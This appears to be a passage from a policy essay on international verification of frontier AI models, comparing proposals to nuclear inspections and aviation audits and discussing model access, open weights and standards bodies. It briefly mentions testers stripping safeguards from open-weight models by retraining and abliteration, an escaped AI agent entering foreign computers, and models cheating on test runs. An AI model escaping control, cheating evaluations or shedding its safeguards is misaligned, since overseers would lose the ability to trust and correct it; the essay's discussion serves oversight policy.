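One Cold War precedent is somewhat encouraging. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorisation. According to Bucknall and colleagues, this was possible because both countries wanted to avoid an accidental war and the early locks were simple enough to explain without giving away weapons secrets. Rules for isolating a test site have the same advantages.

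In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites to compare their methods. The two countries had signed a treaty in 1974 limiting the size of such explosions, but it did not come into force until 1990, after they had agreed on how to check compliance.

The United States and China could try something similar with an open model that neither considers secret. Each would install its monitoring device in the other's laboratory, and both would check whether the records matched. Neither would have to reveal its best model, and if the test failed, engineers could fix the device before anyone relied on it.

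Bucknall and colleagues looked at technical risk, not at what politicians would accept, and a low-risk project can still be politically impossible during a trade dispute. They found that American and Chinese researchers work together more than researchers from any other two countries, while the two governments have cooperated far less.

### Secrecy and access to models

Governments that sign a common standard still need access to a model to test it, and even US allies can lose that access. In June 2026 the United States blocked foreign governments, companies and individuals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to MLex's *EU calls for cooperation on frontier AI*.

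The Americans had a serious argument, because a model that finds security holes is valuable to spies and every additional tester adds another way for it to leak. But testers do not need their own copy of the model. They could send questions to a computer in the developer's country, with secure hardware to prove which model answered. That would protect the weights from theft, though the American government could still switch the computer off.

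As a result, middle-sized economies can either depend on foreign AI that its owners may withhold, or use less of it and risk falling behind (Uppsala University, 2026). A memo presented by the university suggests that they pool chips, energy, talent and data to build competitive models together.

Such a partnership would have a model that Washington could not withhold, but it would take years and add another competitor to the race. Countries that mainly want to test American models would do better to negotiate guaranteed access, perhaps in return for strict security at their institutes.

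### Open-weight models

Foreign testers can run an open-weight model without anyone's permission, but nobody can recall it or stop users from removing its safeguards. Rules that rely on monitoring customers or withdrawing a faulty model therefore protect people much less when the model is open-weight.

A standard could deal with this by requiring stricter tests before release. Testers would try to remove the safeguards, both by retraining the model and by abliteration, and then judge the resulting model. If it could carry out a dangerous attack, the developer would have to keep the weights private or find a safeguard that survived these attempts. Such a standard would be harder on open models than on closed ones, which is fair because a company can correct a mistake with a closed model by changing the service.

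The rule would burden small companies and universities that rely on open models, and it would not bind developers in countries that had not adopted it. A model released in one of those countries would then be available in all the others. Agreement between the United States and China therefore matters more for open models than for closed ones, since a company in either country could make the other's restrictions nearly useless by releasing an open model.

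Open weights also help anyone trying to build a standard. The institutes used open models for their first joint tests because every institute could run the same one. *Trusting What You Cannot See* notes that checking is strictly easier when the customer has the weights. A country with a small institute could therefore learn on open models and take part in tests of closed ones later.

### Countries that cannot test for themselves

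The Call, as published by the President of the Republic of Finland, aims to strengthen oversight "without widening the gap between countries in access to the benefits of AI". A strict standard could easily widen that gap. If Kenya barred every model that its own institute had not tested, Kenyans would wait longer than Americans for useful products. If it instead accepted any model with an American certificate, the standard would give it no independent judgement.

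Mutual recognition would be a compromise in which Kenya accepted another institute's report as long as it could read the full records and have part of the test repeated. Kenya might also insist that at least one of the testing institutes be outside the developer's country, because a government may be reluctant to fail a company it hopes will beat China. Kenyan experts could then concentrate on what foreigners test badly, such as safeguards in Kiswahili.

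This would still leave Kenya dependent on other governments for the hacking tests, but no country has enough specialists to examine every model. It is more important that countries can challenge the reports they rely on.

### The slowness of standards bodies

Committees write standards slowly because they have to hear objections and reach agreement, which is also why companies and governments accept the result. AI keeps advancing while they work. Ansari reports that the computing power used to train frontier models has doubled about every six months. At that rate, it grows 64-fold in the three years a committee might take to write a document, and the gap between the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations and California's 10²⁶ is only about 20 months of growth.

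The EU can update its threshold, but Ansari points out that the AI Act contains no formula for doing so automatically. A yearly review would help, though officials would still have to choose a new number and companies would lobby them about it.

A better solution is to leave particular tests out of the formal standard, since they become outdated quickly. The AI institutes could keep a separate list of current tests and change it every few months. A regulator would require companies to use the latest list. Companies would have less notice of new requirements, and the institutes would gain a good deal of power, so the standard would need a procedure for appeals.

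### Nuclear inspections

Stubb and Støre want a body like the IAEA, the nuclear inspection agency. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, a country without nuclear weapons declares what nuclear material it has and where it is kept. IAEA inspectors compare the accounts with what they find and take samples. They also leave seals and cameras to detect whether anyone moves material between visits. If the figures do not match, the agency's board can report the country to the UN Security Council.

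Data centres and chips suit this method fairly well. According to Ansari, outsiders can detect computing power, deny others access to it, and count it. A country could declare its large clusters, let inspectors seal the monitoring devices, and explain any missing chips. Ansari argues that hardware need only show tampering, not prevent it, and IAEA seals work the same way.

The method fails once training is over. The IAEA puts the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb at 8 kilograms, and a country that gives some of its plutonium away has less left. A developer, however, can copy a model's weights onto a few disks and still have the original. AI also has no equivalent threshold, because a model's measured ability depends on the harness, the software built around it.

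Inspecting only declared sites has a poor record too. Iraq ran a secret nuclear weapons programme while the IAEA inspected its declared material, and inspectors uncovered the programme's full extent only after the 1991 Gulf War. The agency then drew up an agreement that gives its inspectors wider access, but each country decides whether to sign. AI inspectors would need similar rights of access from the start, and these are the rights governments are least willing to grant.

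The treaty also treats countries unequally, because the five recognised nuclear powers do not have to let the IAEA inspect their weapons programmes. An AI agreement with a similar exemption for the United States and China would leave out most frontier developers.

The nuclear bargain promised help with civilian nuclear technology to countries that gave up nuclear weapons, and that part is worth copying. Ansari cites Belfield's proposal for a similar Secure Chips Agreement, and Baker and colleagues suggest that checks on how buyers use exported chips could replace some sweeping export bans. China would then gain something from inspections. But American politicians would have to believe that the checks worked, and the hardware is years from being ready.

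### Aviation audits

International aviation has a more modest system that suits AI safety testing better. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, sets minimum safety standards and since 1999 has also audited whether governments can enforce them. Its auditors check whether a country has suitable laws, an authority with enough powers and trained inspectors, and a way of fixing the problems it finds. They mostly do not inspect airlines or aircraft.

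Countries generally recognise each other's certificates if these meet the minimum standards, so Kenya does not have to test every Boeing that lands in Nairobi. ICAO cannot fine anyone, but other governments can act on its findings. In 2015 it reported serious concerns about Thailand's oversight of aviation safety. Later that year the American aviation authority downgraded Thailand's safety rating, which barred Thai airlines from starting new services to the United States.

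The United States and China are rivals, but both belong to ICAO and accept its audits. This is possible partly because the auditors read inspection records and interview officials, which does not require access to an aircraft maker's secrets. An AI auditor could likewise examine how an institute tests models without seeing the models' weights.

Countries have a stronger reason to comply in aviation than in AI, however, because a government can refuse to let a foreign airliner land. An escaped AI agent can enter a computer in another country without permission, and a model that its developer uses only internally may never be sold abroad. American and Chinese developers also have large home markets, while a Thai airline that cannot fly abroad loses much of its business.

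Aviation regulators also know much more about what they regulate than AI testers do. They can draw on decades of accident investigations, and a certified aircraft does not become far more capable when someone gives it better software tools, as an AI model can. AI testers still disagree about how to count a test run in which the model cheated.

Even in aviation, audits of governments do not catch everything. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after the American regulator left much of the certification work to Boeing's own employees. AI companies also do most of their own testing, so anyone auditing an AI regulator should look closely at how much of a company's evidence the regulator has checked itself.

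An audit of this kind could begin before governments agree on a single test. Auditors would check whether each country's institute has a legal right to see models, secure places to run them, enough trained staff, and records that another institute could follow. Britain's institute would probably do well on skill and badly on legal rights. The EU's AI Office has the rights, but it would have to show that its small staff could use them.
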